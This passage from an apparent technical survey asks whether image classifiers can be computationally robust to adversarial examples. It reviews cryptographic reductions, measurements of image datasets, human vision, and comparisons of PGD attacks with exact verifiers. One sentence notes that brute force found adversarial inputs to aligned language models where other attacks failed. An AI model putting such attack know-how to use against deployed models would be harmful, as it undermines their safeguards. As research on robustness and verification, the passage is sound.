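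The proof shows that no efficient algorithm can solve more than about 70% of the bundles. Suppose one could. An attacker who has to solve a single formula could then hide it at a random position among 1,234 others that it generated itself, and give the algorithm the whole bundle. Solving a bundle means solving at least half of its formulas, and the algorithm can't distinguish the attacker's formula from the others. The attacker would therefore solve its formula at least 35% of the time, although efficient attackers are supposed to succeed at most 5% of the time. The last step joins about 2,200 bundles and requires a solution to every one. A known theorem on repeated puzzles then implies that any efficient algorithm has a negligible success rate.

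So under these conditions, a classifier's computational robustness can exceed its information-theoretic robustness only if satisfiability is hard on typical instances from some efficient source. The theorem does not prove the converse. Most computer scientists already expect problems of this kind to be hard, but that would not mean that photographs contain such hardness.

### Puzzles without solutions

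The conclusion is also weaker than the existence of a one-way function, which would require each puzzle to come with its solution. The procedure in Theorem 18 trains a classifier, draws an input and writes down a formula, but it never obtains an adversarial example, which would be the solution. Garg and colleagues leave open whether computational robustness could yield a one-way function in some other way.

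In the signed task, the source holds the secret key for each input, so it could alter an input to fool the underlying classifier and sign the altered version too. It would then have both an input and an adversarial example that nobody else could find. Photographs have no such source. If they had adversarial examples that were hard to find, there might be nobody who could have produced a photograph and its adversarial example together. So, as far as anyone has proved, classifiers of natural data could be computationally robust even if encryption were impossible.

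### When the pattern is hidden from the learner

Degwekar and colleagues reach a stronger conclusion for patterns hidden from the learner. They show that if a task has an efficient robust classifier but no efficient algorithm can learn one, then one-way functions exist. If the task also satisfies some further conditions, a weak form of public-key cryptography exists too.

Their proof relies on an attacker that defeats every learned classifier with the same changes. In the pseudorandom strips, for example, such an attacker can set the first bit of every strip to 0. The proof applies this attacker to both classes and looks at the two sets of altered inputs. In the strips, one set now contains coin flips after the first bit, and the other contains the output of a pseudorandom generator. In general the two sets have these properties:

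- They are far apart, because a robust classifier exists and can still tell them apart after the attack.
- Efficient algorithms cannot tell them apart, because otherwise an efficient learner could use the difference to classify altered inputs.

In the version they state, a test with unlimited time can be right more than 95% of the time about which set an input came from, while every efficient test is right less than about 55% of the time. They note that the exact numbers matter little as long as there is a gap.

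Two distributions like this give a one-way function that takes a label and some random bits and outputs an altered example with that label. The function is easy to compute if the examples are easy to generate. Anyone who could invert it could recover the label and so tell the two sets apart. Unlike in the puzzles of Theorem 18, the source knows the solution, because it chooses the label before it produces the example.

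Some altered examples may be possible under both labels, so an inverter that always returned the less likely label would be correct as an inverter but useless as a test. The inverter has to choose at random among all the inputs that could have produced the output (its preimages), which is called distributional inversion. Binnendyk, Carmosino and colleagues (2021), in *Learning with distributional inverters*, draw on older results showing that this requirement is no real obstacle, because a method that finds some preimage for every efficient function can be turned into one that finds random preimages.

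### Attacks that look like ordinary data

Głuch, Nagarajan and colleagues prove a related result in *The Good, the Bad and the Ugly* (2024) for attackers who aren't bound by a perturbation budget. Their attacker must send a batch of inputs that looks like ordinary data to every defender with comparable computing power, but that each of these defenders still labels wrongly too often. They call this a transferable attack because the same batch works against every such defender, which is a stronger requirement than fooling one classifier.

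They show that if a task allows a transferable attack, there are two distributions that are easy to sample and far apart, but that circuits up to a stated size cannot distinguish. The natural choice is the distribution of the attacker's inputs and the distribution of ordinary inputs. By definition, the defender cannot tell these apart, but they must differ because a classifier with error ε on ordinary data has error above 2ε on the attacker's inputs.

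Such pairs usually yield pseudorandom generators, which in turn yield encryption. Głuch and colleagues don't claim this for their pair, because generating it requires fresh examples from the task. A standard pseudorandom generator must be a self-contained program whose only input is a random seed.

They also identify tasks where such attacks are impossible. The VC dimension of a class of labelling rules is the largest number of points that the rules can label in every possible combination. If the correct rule comes from a class whose VC dimension grows no faster than the input length, a defender with polynomial resources can detect or withstand any batch, even one from an attacker with unlimited computing power. Hidden structure of this kind therefore requires a richer class of rules. This doesn't settle the question for images, because nobody knows a simple class that contains the rule people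 use to recognise cats.

### Whether photographs meet the conditions

The converse theorems rest on conditions that are easy to state for artificial tasks. For photographs, three of them are doubtful.

Theorem 18 and Degwekar and colleagues' result both need a program that generates examples efficiently. A camera is not a program, and a large collection of photographs cannot replace one. The efficient algorithms that try to solve the puzzles in Theorem 18 may contain stored information, so if the photographs came from a fixed collection, an algorithm could store an adversarial example for each of them. The recipe with a gap of 90 percentage points would also use about four trillion fresh photographs of 224 by 224 pixels with 24 bits per pixel, even if the classifier were trained only once.

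Garg and colleagues suggest sampling images from a generative model by choosing a label and then generating an image for it. The theorem would then apply to the model's images, but it might not carry over to photographs. If no efficient test could tell the two kinds of image apart, efficient attackers would succeed equally often on both, because running an efficient attack and checking the result is itself an efficient test. The success rate of unbounded attackers could still differ, because no efficient test can measure it. Photographs might have adversarial examples where generated images had none, or the reverse, so the gap between efficient and unbounded attackers could exist for only one kind of image.

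The theorems, like the general definition of computational robustness, concern inputs of growing size, but a dataset has one fixed image size. Taking the same pictures at increasing resolution would give a sequence of tasks with growing inputs, but there is no reason to expect adversarial examples to become harder to find with resolution. At a fixed size, the amplification steps of Theorem 18 do not give the stated conclusion.

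Part of the theorem still holds for a particular classifier. If no attacker who takes fewer than s steps can fool the classifier more than 5% of the time, then no algorithm with slightly fewer steps can solve more than 5% of the formulas that describe attacks on it. These formulas are huge, however. A network that does a billion multiplications of 8-bit numbers would need several hundred billion variables, because each multiplication takes a few hundred logical operations. Głuch and colleagues' result suits fixed sizes better, because they state explicit limits on the size of attacker and defender instead of using polynomial time.

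The third condition is that the attacker is universal. In Degwekar and colleagues' proof, one set of changes must defeat every classifier that an efficient algorithm could learn, so the two sets of altered inputs can be fixed before anyone has chosen a classifier. If the attacker can see the classifier first, each classifier has its own pair of altered sets. A classifier may fail on its own pair while another separates that pair easily, in which case no single pair is hard for every classifier. Degwekar and colleagues say they do not know whether their conclusion holds for such attackers.

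Attacks on image classifiers are commonly tailored to one model, though some of the resulting images also fool other models. Głuch and colleagues discuss an earlier conjecture by Tramèr and co-authors that this happens generally between accurate but non-robust models. Tramèr and co-authors themselves found that it held between models of the same class but not in general. Such transfer is far from an attack that defeats every classifier anyone could efficiently learn, so this proof would not give one-way functions even if robust image classifiers turned out to be very hard to learn.

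### What learners could do without one-way functions

The converse results also imply that if one-way functions did not exist, no task that meets Degwekar and colleagues' conditions could be hard to learn robustly. Signature schemes would not exist either, so the signed tasks would give no protection. Theorem 18 would still leave room for adversarial examples that are hard to find, because hard puzzles could exist even if no one could generate them together with their solutions.

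Binnendyk and colleagues cite a 1990 result by Impagliazzo and Levin about predicting the next element of a sequence produced by an efficient process. An efficient learner can do this well on average if and only if one-way functions do not exist. So if they did not exist, and a list of photographs, each followed by its label, came from such a process, an efficient learner could see the next photograph and predict its label.

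Binnendyk and colleagues' own result shows how inverting a source can help with learning. Many learning algorithms only work if the inputs are uniformly random, and they note that nobody judges an image classifier on random pixels. Their method moves the problem to the random bits that the source uses:

1. Take an efficient program that turns random bits r into examples x.
2. Learn the function that takes r and returns the label of the example that the program makes from r. The bits are uniformly random, so an algorithm for uniform inputs can be used.
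3. To label a new example x, use distributional inversion to find bits that could have produced it, and apply the learned function to those bits.

In step 2 the learner must be able to get a label for any example it chooses. For images, a person would have to label pictures from a generator, which is reasonable because the pictures look like the ones the classifier will later see. The learning algorithm for uniform inputs is a harder requirement, because the absence of one-way functions does not by itself give one for every kind of labelling rule. Binnendyk and colleagues get both the algorithm and the inverter from a stronger assumption, that an efficient test can separate random strings from those a small circuit could produce.

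For product distributions, they can invert the source without any assumption. Combining this with a known learning algorithm for uniform inputs gives an algorithm that learns a class of simple circuits over any product distribution in somewhat more than polynomial time. So independent coordinates also do little to hide structure from this kind of learner.

According to Servedio (2025), in *The Probably Approximately Correct Learning Model in Computational Learning Theory*, the proofs that rule out efficient learning whatever form the learner's answer takes rely on average-case hardness assumptions, often called cryptographic assumptions. If those assumptions were false, the proofs would no longer hold, but that alone would not provide a learning algorithm.

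Also, a classifier can predict accurately on ordinary examples without being robust. The inverter in step 3 works on examples that the source typically produces, and an altered photograph may not be one of them. This is easy to fix against a universal attacker, because we can add the attacker's changes to the program that generates the examples and train the learner on altered photographs with the labels of the originals. But if the attacker chooses its changes after seeing the finished classifier, the learner has no fixed source to invert.

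## Measurements of image data and human vision

If some classifier for photographs is information-theoretically robust, then classifying photographs robustly does not require hidden structure in the data. Signature-like features could then matter only for the weaker classifiers that people manage to train. Some researchers have measured collections of images to look for signs that no information-theoretically robust classifier can exist. Others point to people, who seem to classify photographs robustly, as evidence that one can.

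The measurements scale each pixel value from 0 to 1. Some cap the attacker's change to each value, usually at ε = 8/255 (about 0.031) for small colour photographs. Others cap the Euclidean length of the whole change, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes.

### Distances between classes

No classifier can be robust on two images with different labels that lie within 2ε of each other. An attacker can move both to their midpoint, where the classifier gives a single label and is wrong about one of them. Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, searched four standard image datasets for such pairs. They found the nearest training image with a different label for each training image, and also measured the distance from each test image to the training set.

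| Collection | Contents | Usual ε | Closest pair, training set | Closest pair, test to training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | handwritten digits | 0.1 | 0.737 | 0.812 |
| CIFAR-10 | small photographs in ten classes | 0.031 | 0.212 | 0.220 |
| SVHN | photographed house numbers | 0.031 | 0.094 | 0.110 |
| Restricted ImageNet | photographs from some ImageNet classes | 0.005 | 0.180 | 0.224 |

Every distance exceeds 2ε. The margin is smallest for SVHN, where the distance is 0.094 and 2ε is 0.062, and SVHN meets the condition only after Yang and colleagues excluded three of its 73,257 training images, which were duplicates with conflicting labels or very noisy. Restricted ImageNet also contains a few duplicates and noisy images.

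Yang and colleagues then prove that whenever classes lie at least 2r apart, some classifier is accurate and withstands every change smaller than r. This classifier measures the distance from an input to the nearest possible member of each class and picks the closest class. A cat picture starts at distance 0 from the cats and at least 2r from the dogs, so after a change smaller than r, it is less than r from the cats and more than r from the dogs.

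Optimal transport, the mathematics of finding the best matching between two distributions, turns the same idea into a limit on accuracy. Suppose a set of 10,000 images contains 500 non-overlapping pairs, and the two images in each pair have different labels and are less than 2ε apart. Under attack, every classifier makes at least one mistake per pair, so none can exceed 95% accuracy. Bhagoji, Cullina and Mittal used this method in 2019. Yang and colleagues report that the unavoidable error on standard datasets is zero for typical budgets, as expected from distances like those in the table.

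These results are weaker than they look, because a finite collection of high-dimensional points is almost always spread out. For example, in a set of 50,000 images of pure noise, each with 3,072 independent pixel values like a CIFAR-10 image, the closest pair will typically differ by about 0.9 in some pixel value. If each image is labeled by a coin flip, the set passes the separation test far more easily than CIFAR-10 does, and its optimal-transport limit is also zero. Yet no classifier can beat guessing on a new noise image, even without an attacker.

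Yang and colleagues note that their theorem concerns every image the source could produce, while their table covers only collected images, so they have to assume that the collected images are representative. They also point out that standard datasets are clean and contain few dogs that look like cats. In *Empirically Measuring Concentration*, Mahloujifar, Zhang and colleagues (2019) similarly criticize the optimal-transport work for not relating the matching in a sample to the matching in the underlying distribution.

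Separation between classes also doesn't show whether an efficient learner can find a robust rule. The classes in the pseudorandom strips described earlier are far apart, as they are in the photographs. A robust rule for the strips exists, but no efficient learner can find it.

### How quickly errors spread

Even when classes are far apart, a classifier that makes some mistakes can be easy to fool because of concentration of measure, the effect behind the coin-flip attack in the previous section. Suppose the inputs are Gaussian noise in 3,072 dimensions and a classifier is wrong on 5% of them. The fewest inputs lie near a mistake when a flat boundary separates the mistakes from the other inputs. Even then, 26% of all inputs lie within distance 1 of a mistake and 91% lie within distance 3, although a typical input has length 55.

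Whether photographs behave this way has to be measured. Mahloujifar and colleagues use a concentration function h(α, ε), the smallest share of inputs that can lie in or within ε of a region containing at least a share α of them. For the noise above, h(5%, 3) is 91%. If a mistake means disagreeing with the true label of the altered input, any classifier with error α has an adversarial risk of at least h(α, ε). A small h for photographs would therefore leave room for a robust classifier.

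Computing h exactly would require knowing the distribution and searching through every possible region. Mahloujifar and colleagues replace the distribution with a dataset and search only simple regions. When the attacker's limit applies to each pixel, their regions consist of everything outside a union of T boxes. Among the regions that contain the required share of the images, they look for the one whose ε-neighbourhood contains the fewest images. They prove that if the family of regions is simple enough, the answer on the dataset is close to the true answer for that family. If T and the number of images grow together at suitable rates, the answer converges to h itself. They could not use regions defined by neural networks, because nobody has a suitable bound on how complex such regions become once they are expanded by ε.

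On benchmark image datasets, they found that the best robustly trained models of 2019 made far more errors under attack than concentration requires in most settings, so concentration alone doesn't account for the weakness of those models. In an earlier, rougher attempt, Gilmer and co-authors found a region containing 1% of MNIST whose average Euclidean distance from the digits was 6.59. *Improved Estimation of Concentration Under ℓp-Norm Distance Metrics Using Half Spaces* (2021) later refined the method by using regions bounded by a flat cut.

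Finding a region that spreads slowly shows, up to sampling error, that the limit on robustness is mild. Failing to find one doesn't show that the limit is severe, because the family of regions searched might have been too simple. The convergence theorem doesn't settle this for a dataset of fixed size, because it describes what happens as the number of images goes to infinity.

The region is also chosen without using the labels. It marks a place where a classifier could make errors without losing much robustness, which may not match the errors any classifier actually makes. *Understanding Intrinsic Robustness Using Label Uncertainty* (2021) therefore counts only regions that meet a condition on how uncertain the labels are. Even a suitable region doesn't show how hard it is to learn the corresponding classifier. Mahloujifar and colleagues warn that finding the best classifier their calculation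 allows might be much harder than showing it could exist, "or even infeasible". They set that question aside, although it is the one that hidden structure would affect.

### Volume and resolution

Pal, Sulam and Vidal (2023) count a class as localised if nearly all of it lies in a region of image space with volume at most C·e^(−an), where n is the number of pixel values and a and C are constants. They prove that a robust classifier can exist only if at least one class is localised. Localisation alone is not sufficient, since two localised classes could still lie next to each other, but it becomes sufficient if the classes are also separated in a strong enough sense.

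In June 2026, Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues measured this in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, using photographs of vegetable seeds, photographs of food, and AI-generated images labelled by the generator that made them. They shrank each picture to several sizes to vary the number of pixels while keeping the content the same. For each class, they fitted the smallest box around the images, aligned with the directions in which the images vary most, and computed λ = −ln(volume)/n, where n is the number of dimensions. The geometric mean of the box's side lengths is then e^(−λ).

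For the seeds, λ averaged 0.80 at 32 × 32 pixels and 2.91 at 96 × 96, so the average side shrank from 0.45 to about 0.05. λ also rose from 0.82 to 2.27 for food and from 1.28 to 2.70 for the generated images. The classes therefore look localised, and more so at higher resolution.

These values need some discounting. At 96 × 96 pixels n is 27,648, but the seed collection has only 300 pictures per class. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues expanded each class to at least 30,000 by flipping, rotating, cropping and compressing the originals, which they describe as a numerical device that doesn't faithfully sample the class. Having barely more images than dimensions makes the box too small even for ideal data. For independent Gaussian samples, the effect is roughly 0.4 in λ at the larger size and 0.03 at the smaller one. That leaves most of the rise unexplained, but 100 variants of the same picture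 are far from independent, so the effect could be larger. Some rise is also expected for any smooth picture, because neighbouring pixels become more alike as the resolution goes up.

The measurements do remove one argument that adversarial examples are inevitable. Shafahi and co-authors had proved in 2019 that, for classes spread over the cube of all possible images, an input is either misclassified or has an adversarial example with probability at least

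1 − U·e^(−πnγ) / (2π√(nγ)),

where γ is the mean squared change per pixel value and U is the highest density that the class reaches anywhere. If U stays bounded, this probability approaches 1 as images grow. But a class confined to a box of volume e^(−λn) must have a density of at least e^(λn) somewhere, and then the bound is useless unless πγ exceeds λ. Typical attacks use a γ of 10⁻⁴ or less, while the smallest λ in the study is 0.66. With λ = 0.80, the theorem would start to apply at a γ of about 0.25, and a change that large is enough to turn any picture into uniform grey.

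So adversarial examples aren't theoretically inevitable for these images. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues consider it generally intractable to check whether classes of real images are also separated enough to guarantee a robust classifier.

They also attacked trained networks of four designs, with and without defences, at resolutions from 64 × 64 to 400 × 400. As the resolution rose, the mean squared change needed to fool the most robust network on 90% of the images fell about sixfold for food and more than twentyfold for the generated images. The Euclidean length of the change rose from about 2 to about 5 for food, but an image's Euclidean length grows about sixfold over the same range, so the change became smaller relative to the image.

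Computational robustness would require adversarial examples to become harder to find as resolution grows. For these networks, adversarial examples stayed easy to find, and the attack needed smaller and smaller changes. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues leave open whether the cause is the geometry of high dimensions, the data or the design of the networks.

### Images for which the best classifier is known

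Nobody can compute the most accurate possible classifier for real photographs, so it is hard to tell whether a network fails because of the data or the training. Richardson and Weiss (2020), in *A Bayes-Optimal View on Adversarial Examples*, avoided this problem by drawing their images from known probability models. They used real collections of celebrity faces and handwritten digits, and fitted a separate model to each of two classes, such as smiling and not smiling faces. Each model approximates a curved surface in pixel space by many small flat patches with a little noise around them. The most accurate possible classifier for the generated images compares the probabilities that the two models assign to an image. Richardson and Weiss built 12 face tasks and 3 digit tasks this way, and the images are somewhat blurred but recognisable.

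The most accurate classifier can be easy to fool. Suppose there is one measurement, normally distributed around 0 with a standard deviation of 0.01 for class 1 and 1 for class 2. The most accurate rule assigns everything within 0.03 of zero to class 1, so an attacker can push any member of class 1 over the boundary with a tiny change. Moving the boundary out to 0.3 would protect class 1 but mislabel about 24% of class 2 instead of 2%. Richardson and Weiss prove more generally that the most accurate classifier is vulnerable when one class is extremely thin in some direction and the other is not. If the classes have the same thickness, their patches have the same spread, and the patches of different classes lie well apart, the most accurate classifier is robust in any number of dimensions.

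They produced both kinds of dataset and measured the average Euclidean length of the change needed to fool each classifier. For the face images, changes averaging below 1.5 are almost invisible, while those averaging around 3 plainly alter the face. On the male/female task, fooling the best classifier required an average change of 3.3 in the symmetric version of the data and 0.9 in the asymmetric version.

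On symmetric data, a neural network could in principle learn a rule that is both accurate and robust. Richardson and Weiss trained convolutional networks, the standard design for images, on all 15 symmetric datasets, and every network was accurate but easy to fool. On the smiling task, the average change needed to fool the classifier was 3.14 for the best possible classifier and 0.86 for the network. Making the networks wider or deeper didn't help, nor did training on up to a million images. A support vector machine with a radial kernel reached 2.23 on the same training data. It labels an image by its similarity to stored examples and tries to keep the boundary between classes far from them.

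In these tasks, then, a robust classifier exists, and an efficient algorithm comes close to it with ordinary amounts of data. This matches the last explanation on Bubeck and colleagues' list, that the algorithm in use is at fault. The evidence that nothing is hidden in these tasks is the success of the support vector machine. Drawing the images from mixtures of Gaussians doesn't show this, because the hidden-subspace task, on which the statistical query learners fail, is also built from such mixtures.

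Richardson and Weiss found the same pattern on real images, though less clearly. They trained the classifiers on five tasks with face photographs and on ten pairs of CIFAR-10 classes, and the radial support vector machine was again the hardest to fool. On the CIFAR-10 pairs, however, its accuracy was on average 7% lower than the network's, so the comparison does not show that a classifier can be both robust and as accurate as the network. The measured distances also depend on the attacks used. Each attack gives only an upper bound on the smallest change that fools a classifier, so a better attack might fool the support vector machine with a smaller change.

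*Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024), a textbook, explains that a classifier can correctly classify every input the source produces and still behave arbitrarily elsewhere, so even an optimal classifier may have adversarial examples if the data leave part of the input space empty. The volume measurements suggest that photographs leave nearly all of it empty. *Adversarial robustness for latent models* (2021) studies how such low-dimensional structure affects the best classifier's boundary, using image models of the same kind fitted to MNIST.

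Lack of data is a rival explanation for the failures on real images. Yang and colleagues trained a network on CIFAR-10 with altered images included. It withstood their attack on 93% of training images but only 44% of test images. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) likewise argues that the difficulty lies in learning robust classifiers that generalise, and emphasises the amount of training data. It mostly studies networks whose output cannot change faster than their input, because these have a guaranteed minimum accuracy under attack.

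Bubeck and colleagues prove that a shortage of data need not stop a learner with unlimited time. If the robust classifier is on a finite list of candidates, the learner can test each one against every permitted change to the training examples and keep the one with the fewest errors. The number of examples needed grows with the logarithm of the length of the list, so squaring the number of candidates only doubles it. They extend the argument to continuous families of distributions, including those that neural networks can generate. However, the search takes time proportional to the length of the list. In practice, a shortage of computing can therefore look like a shortage of data, since more examples may help a fast algorithm find a classifier that a slow one could have found with fewer.

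Accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10 has improved but is still lower than accuracy on unaltered images. In 2018, Bubeck and colleagues reported that the best defence had less than 50% accuracy under very small changes. *A Notion of Uniqueness for the Adversarial Bayes Classifier* (2024) cites 71% at ε = 8/255, compared with more than 99% for the most accurate networks without an attack.

### Are people robust classifiers?

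None of these measurements proves that a robust classifier for photographs exists. A more persuasive reason to believe in one is that people appear to classify photographs robustly. Bubeck and colleagues use this to answer a theorem by Fawzi and co-authors, who consider images that a smooth generator makes from Gaussian noise. They proved that no classifier of such images is robust to changes much larger than L, the most by which the generator can stretch a small change in its noise. If people do classify photographs robustly, as Bubeck and colleagues assume, then any generator that fits photographs must have a very large L, and the theorem barely limits how robust a classifier of photographs can be.

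Part of that premise holds by definition. *Revisiting Adversarial Risk* (2018) treats a person as the best possible classifier, because people supply the labels in many tasks and also judge whether a change matters. On that assumption, it proves that a classifier can be both as accurate as possible and robust. But people cannot be tested against a standard they set themselves. A change that nobody can notice will not alter anybody's answer, so people are automatically robust to it. The harder cases are changes that are visible but slight, and quick judgements that may differ from the careful ones behind the labels.

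People are also very hard to attack because nobody can compute the gradient of a brain, a reason unrelated to how people see. The gradient gives the effect of a slight change to each pixel value on the answer, and an attacker can compute all of it for a neural network in one backward pass. Estimating it by trial for a person viewing a colour photograph of 224 × 224 pixels would take 150,528 alterations. At one judgement per second, one step of the attack would take about 42 hours. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues allowed up to 5,000 steps when they tested networks, which would take a person about 24 years of continuous viewing. The attack would be even harder in practice because people answer with a word rather than a finely graded score, so a tiny alteration would usually produce no measurable difference.

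The absence of known adversarial images for people is weak evidence that none exist, because no human viewer has faced an attacker like the one in the security game, who may try the classifier on as many inputs as its resources allow. If people are safe only because outsiders cannot read their brains' wiring, they would lose that protection once somebody had a good enough copy of the brain. Computational robustness would not depend on hiding the classifier, just as a signature scheme stays secure when everyone knows the algorithm and the public key.

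Experimenters have used artificial networks as rough models of human vision to find image changes that mislead people. In 2018, Elsayed and co-authors very briefly showed volunteers images altered to fool many vision networks. The alterations shifted the volunteers' answers, but the volunteers had no time for a second look. Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023) found that small changes computed from ordinary networks left people's judgements stable, while changes of similar size computed from robustly trained networks altered them strongly and could steer them towards a chosen category. This counts against the idea that human judgement is stable under every small change. Robust training seems to have made the networks better models of human vision, and therefore more useful for designing images that mislead people.

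The implications of the steered images for robustness depend on how people classify them when they have time to look. If careful viewers agree that an altered image shows the new category, its true label has changed by the human standard. The image would then show that images of different classes can lie closer together than the closest pair in a dataset suggests, and it would no longer be an adversarial example. Gaziv and co-authors limited the Euclidean length of the change, so their budgets can't be compared directly with the per-pixel distances that Yang and colleagues measured.

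In 2022, Guo and co-authors attacked the visual system of monkeys more directly, with images designed to disturb the responses of recorded neurons. The neurons were about as sensitive to small image changes as the units of robustly trained networks. An animal's decisions may be more stable than the responses of its individual neurons, because the brain can combine signals from many neurons. Still, the result removes a reason to assume that biological vision is robust at every stage.

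People seem to be much more robust than ordinary networks, since they easily withstand the changes that defeat those networks, but nobody has shown that they are robust in the information-theoretic sense. Still, a person recognises a picture in a fraction of a second, so the degree of robustness people do have on photographs doesn't require an exponential search, unlike the robust rule for the pseudorandom strips, which apparently does.

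Human success is weaker evidence that a machine can learn the rule. People have a visual system shaped by evolution and everything they have seen since birth, while a learning algorithm may get only labelled pictures. In Degwekar and colleagues' keyed task, anyone with the key can classify robustly and quickly, but no efficient learner can extract the key from examples. If photographs were like that, people could have the equivalent of a key that no efficient learner could extract from labelled pictures.

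## Fast attacks compared with exhaustive search

Researchers can look for a gap between what efficient and unbounded attackers achieve against a particular trained network. They run a fast attack and an exhaustive search on the same test images, then count the adversarial examples that only the search finds. They can't find such a gap by measuring image data.

### Three numbers for one network

A network's robust accuracy is the share of test images it labels correctly under every change within the budget. For most networks nobody can compute this number, so researchers bound it from above and below.

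The upper bound on robust accuracy comes from a fast attack, usually projected gradient descent (PGD). PGD starts from a random point within the budget and uses the gradient to take a small step that increases the network's error. If the step leaves the budget, PGD moves the image back inside. It then repeats the process. The share of images that the network still labels correctly is its accuracy under attack. A better attack might fool the network on more images, so its robust accuracy may be lower than its accuracy under PGD but not higher.

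The lower bound comes from certificates, which are proofs that no change within the budget alters the network's answer. One simple method starts with the range of values each pixel can take within the budget and calculates, layer by layer, the range each unit of the network can take. If the lowest possible score for the correct label is above the highest possible score for every other label, the image has no adversarial example within the budget. The calculated ranges are usually too wide, so the method fails to certify many images that are in fact safe. Certified accuracy is the share of images that the network labels correctly with a certificate. It can never exceed the same network's accuracy under attack (*Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, 2026).

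For each image, a complete verifier with enough time either finds an adversarial example or proves that none exists. It therefore gives the exact robust accuracy and can stand in for the unbounded attacker in the security game.

Suppose a test set has 1,000 images. A fast attack fools the network on 300 of them, including any that the network gets wrong without an attack. Certificates prove another 450 safe, and the remaining 250 are undecided. The accuracy under attack is 70% and the certified accuracy is 45%, so the robust accuracy lies somewhere in between. Any vulnerable images that the attack missed must be among the 250 undecided ones. If a complete verifier finds adversarial examples for 40 of these and proves the other 210 safe, the robust accuracy is 66%, which is 4 percentage points below the accuracy under attack.

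### What an exact search found

Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017), in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, built a complete verifier and compared it with PGD. Their networks consist mainly of rectified linear units, which pass on a positive input unchanged and output zero for a negative one. Once we fix which units are on, the network is a linear function, and standard methods can quickly decide whether any image in that case gets a wrong label. The difficulty is that k units that can switch within the budget allow up to 2ᵏ cases.

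The verifier represents each of these choices by a variable a that must be 0 or 1. If a unit's input x can range from l (below zero) to u (above zero), its output y has to satisfy four conditions:

y ≥ 0, y ≥ x, y ≤ u·a, y ≤ x − l·(1 − a).

The conditions force y = x when a = 1 and y = 0 when a = 0. A solver then looks for an image within the budget that satisfies all the conditions and gets a wrong label. It can rule out many cases at once by letting a take fractional values and showing that even this easier problem has no solution.

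The solver works much better than the worst case suggests. One network for handwritten digits had 4,804 units, and about 121 of them could switch on or off for a typical image at ε = 0.1. That allows more than 10³⁶ combinations, but the solver settled over 95% of the images without splitting the problem into cases. It took 3.5 seconds per image on average.

The table gives results for four digit-recognition networks of the same design, each trained for a different budget, and for two CIFAR-10 networks. The last column is calculated from the other figures and covers only images that the network labels correctly until someone alters them.

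| Images | ε | Error without attack | Error under PGD | Error under exact search | Share of foolable images that PGD missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | 1.89% | 4.11% | 4.38% | 11% |
| MNIST | 0.2 | 4.23% | 9.54% | 10.68% | 18% |
| MNIST | 0.3 | 11.40% | 22.70% | 25.79% | 21% |
| MNIST | 0.4 | 26.13% | 39.22% | 48.98% | 43% |
| CIFAR-10 | 2/255 | 39.14% | 48.23% | 49.84–50.20% | 15–18% |
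| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 72.93% | 76.52% | 77.29–77.60% | 18–23% |

The MNIST test set has 10,000 images, so PGD missed 27 of them at the smallest budget and 976 at the largest. The CIFAR-10 rows give ranges because the solver reached its 20-minute limit on a few images.

The adversarial examples that the fast attack missed on 976 images were not hard to find, so the gap is not a sign of computational robustness. At ε = 0.4 the exact search took about 5 seconds per image on an eight-core machine. An attacker can run the same solver, so the table compares two efficient attackers, one stronger than the other. For the four MNIST networks in the table, and one more for which the solver settled every image, an attacker with 20 minutes per image does as well as an unbounded one.

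Tjeng and colleagues also explain why PGD misses some adversarial examples. PGD starts at a random point and succeeds only if its steps from there lead to an adversarial example. When a very small change is enough to fool the network, such starting points tend to make up much of the space of allowed changes. PGD's success rate falls sharply when the smallest sufficient change is close to the limit ε. Someone could therefore make a network look robust to PGD without cryptography, by training it so that its adversarial examples lie just within that limit.

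### The 2026 verification competition

Verifiers have improved greatly since then, and developers have compared them in an annual competition since 2020. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports results for 13 tools. The winner, α,β-CROWN, combines bounds on what each unit can output with a search over cases. Another entry, SuperSimple, is a deliberately basic tool that runs PGD and then tries to find a certificate without searching over cases. The number of counterexamples it finds therefore shows what a fast attack can do.

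| Task | Cases | Counterexamples found by the winner | Counterexamples found by the PGD baseline | Cases the winner did not settle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence classification | 1,080 | 662 | 662 | 0 |
| Malware classification | 150 | 29 | 29 | 0 |
| CIFAR-100 photographs | 200 | 33 | 33 | 40 |
| TinyImageNet photographs | 200 | 38 | 35 | 23 |
| Networks that are hard to certify | 60 | 11 | 11 | 22 |
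| Boolean formulas written as networks | 100 | 50 | 34 | 0 |
| Planted counterexamples | 60 | 45 | 0 | 1 |

On the sentence and malware tasks, the winner settled every case, and the baseline found every counterexample that exists. On the photograph tasks, the totals are equal or close, but the two tools may not have succeeded on the same images. The people who proposed the CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet tasks chose the images and deliberately kept a few with adversarial examples, so those totals partly reflect that selection.

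The last two rows show that PGD can fail badly on networks designed to defeat it. In the planted task, the proposers built in counterexamples that PGD has trouble finding. The baseline found none of them, but better search found most. The Boolean task reverses the step in Garg and colleagues' Theorem 18 that turns an attack into a formula. It turns a formula into a network, so finding a counterexample is as hard as solving the formula. However, these formulas have at most 100 variables, and four of the tools solved all of them.

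A task with small vision transformers, a newer type of image network, comes closest to a direct search for hidden adversarial examples. It uses CIFAR-10 test images, excluding those that were easy to certify and those on which PGD fooled the network with 100 steps from each of 1,000 starting points. No tool found an adversarial example in the remaining 200 cases, and the winner proved 123 of them safe within 100 seconds each. Another tool, ACT, reported proofs for all 200, but its extra 77 deserve less trust because the competition penalises a false proof only if another tool produces a counterexample.

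For text, *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?* (2023) reported that brute force could find adversarial inputs to language models where the attacks of the time failed. The sentence task in the competition is much easier because a separate model has already turned each sentence into 30 numbers, and the verifier examines a small classifier that takes those numbers as input. A counterexample is a set of 30 numbers close to those of rephrased sentences, and there may be no sentence that produces it.

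### Attacked and certified records on CIFAR-10

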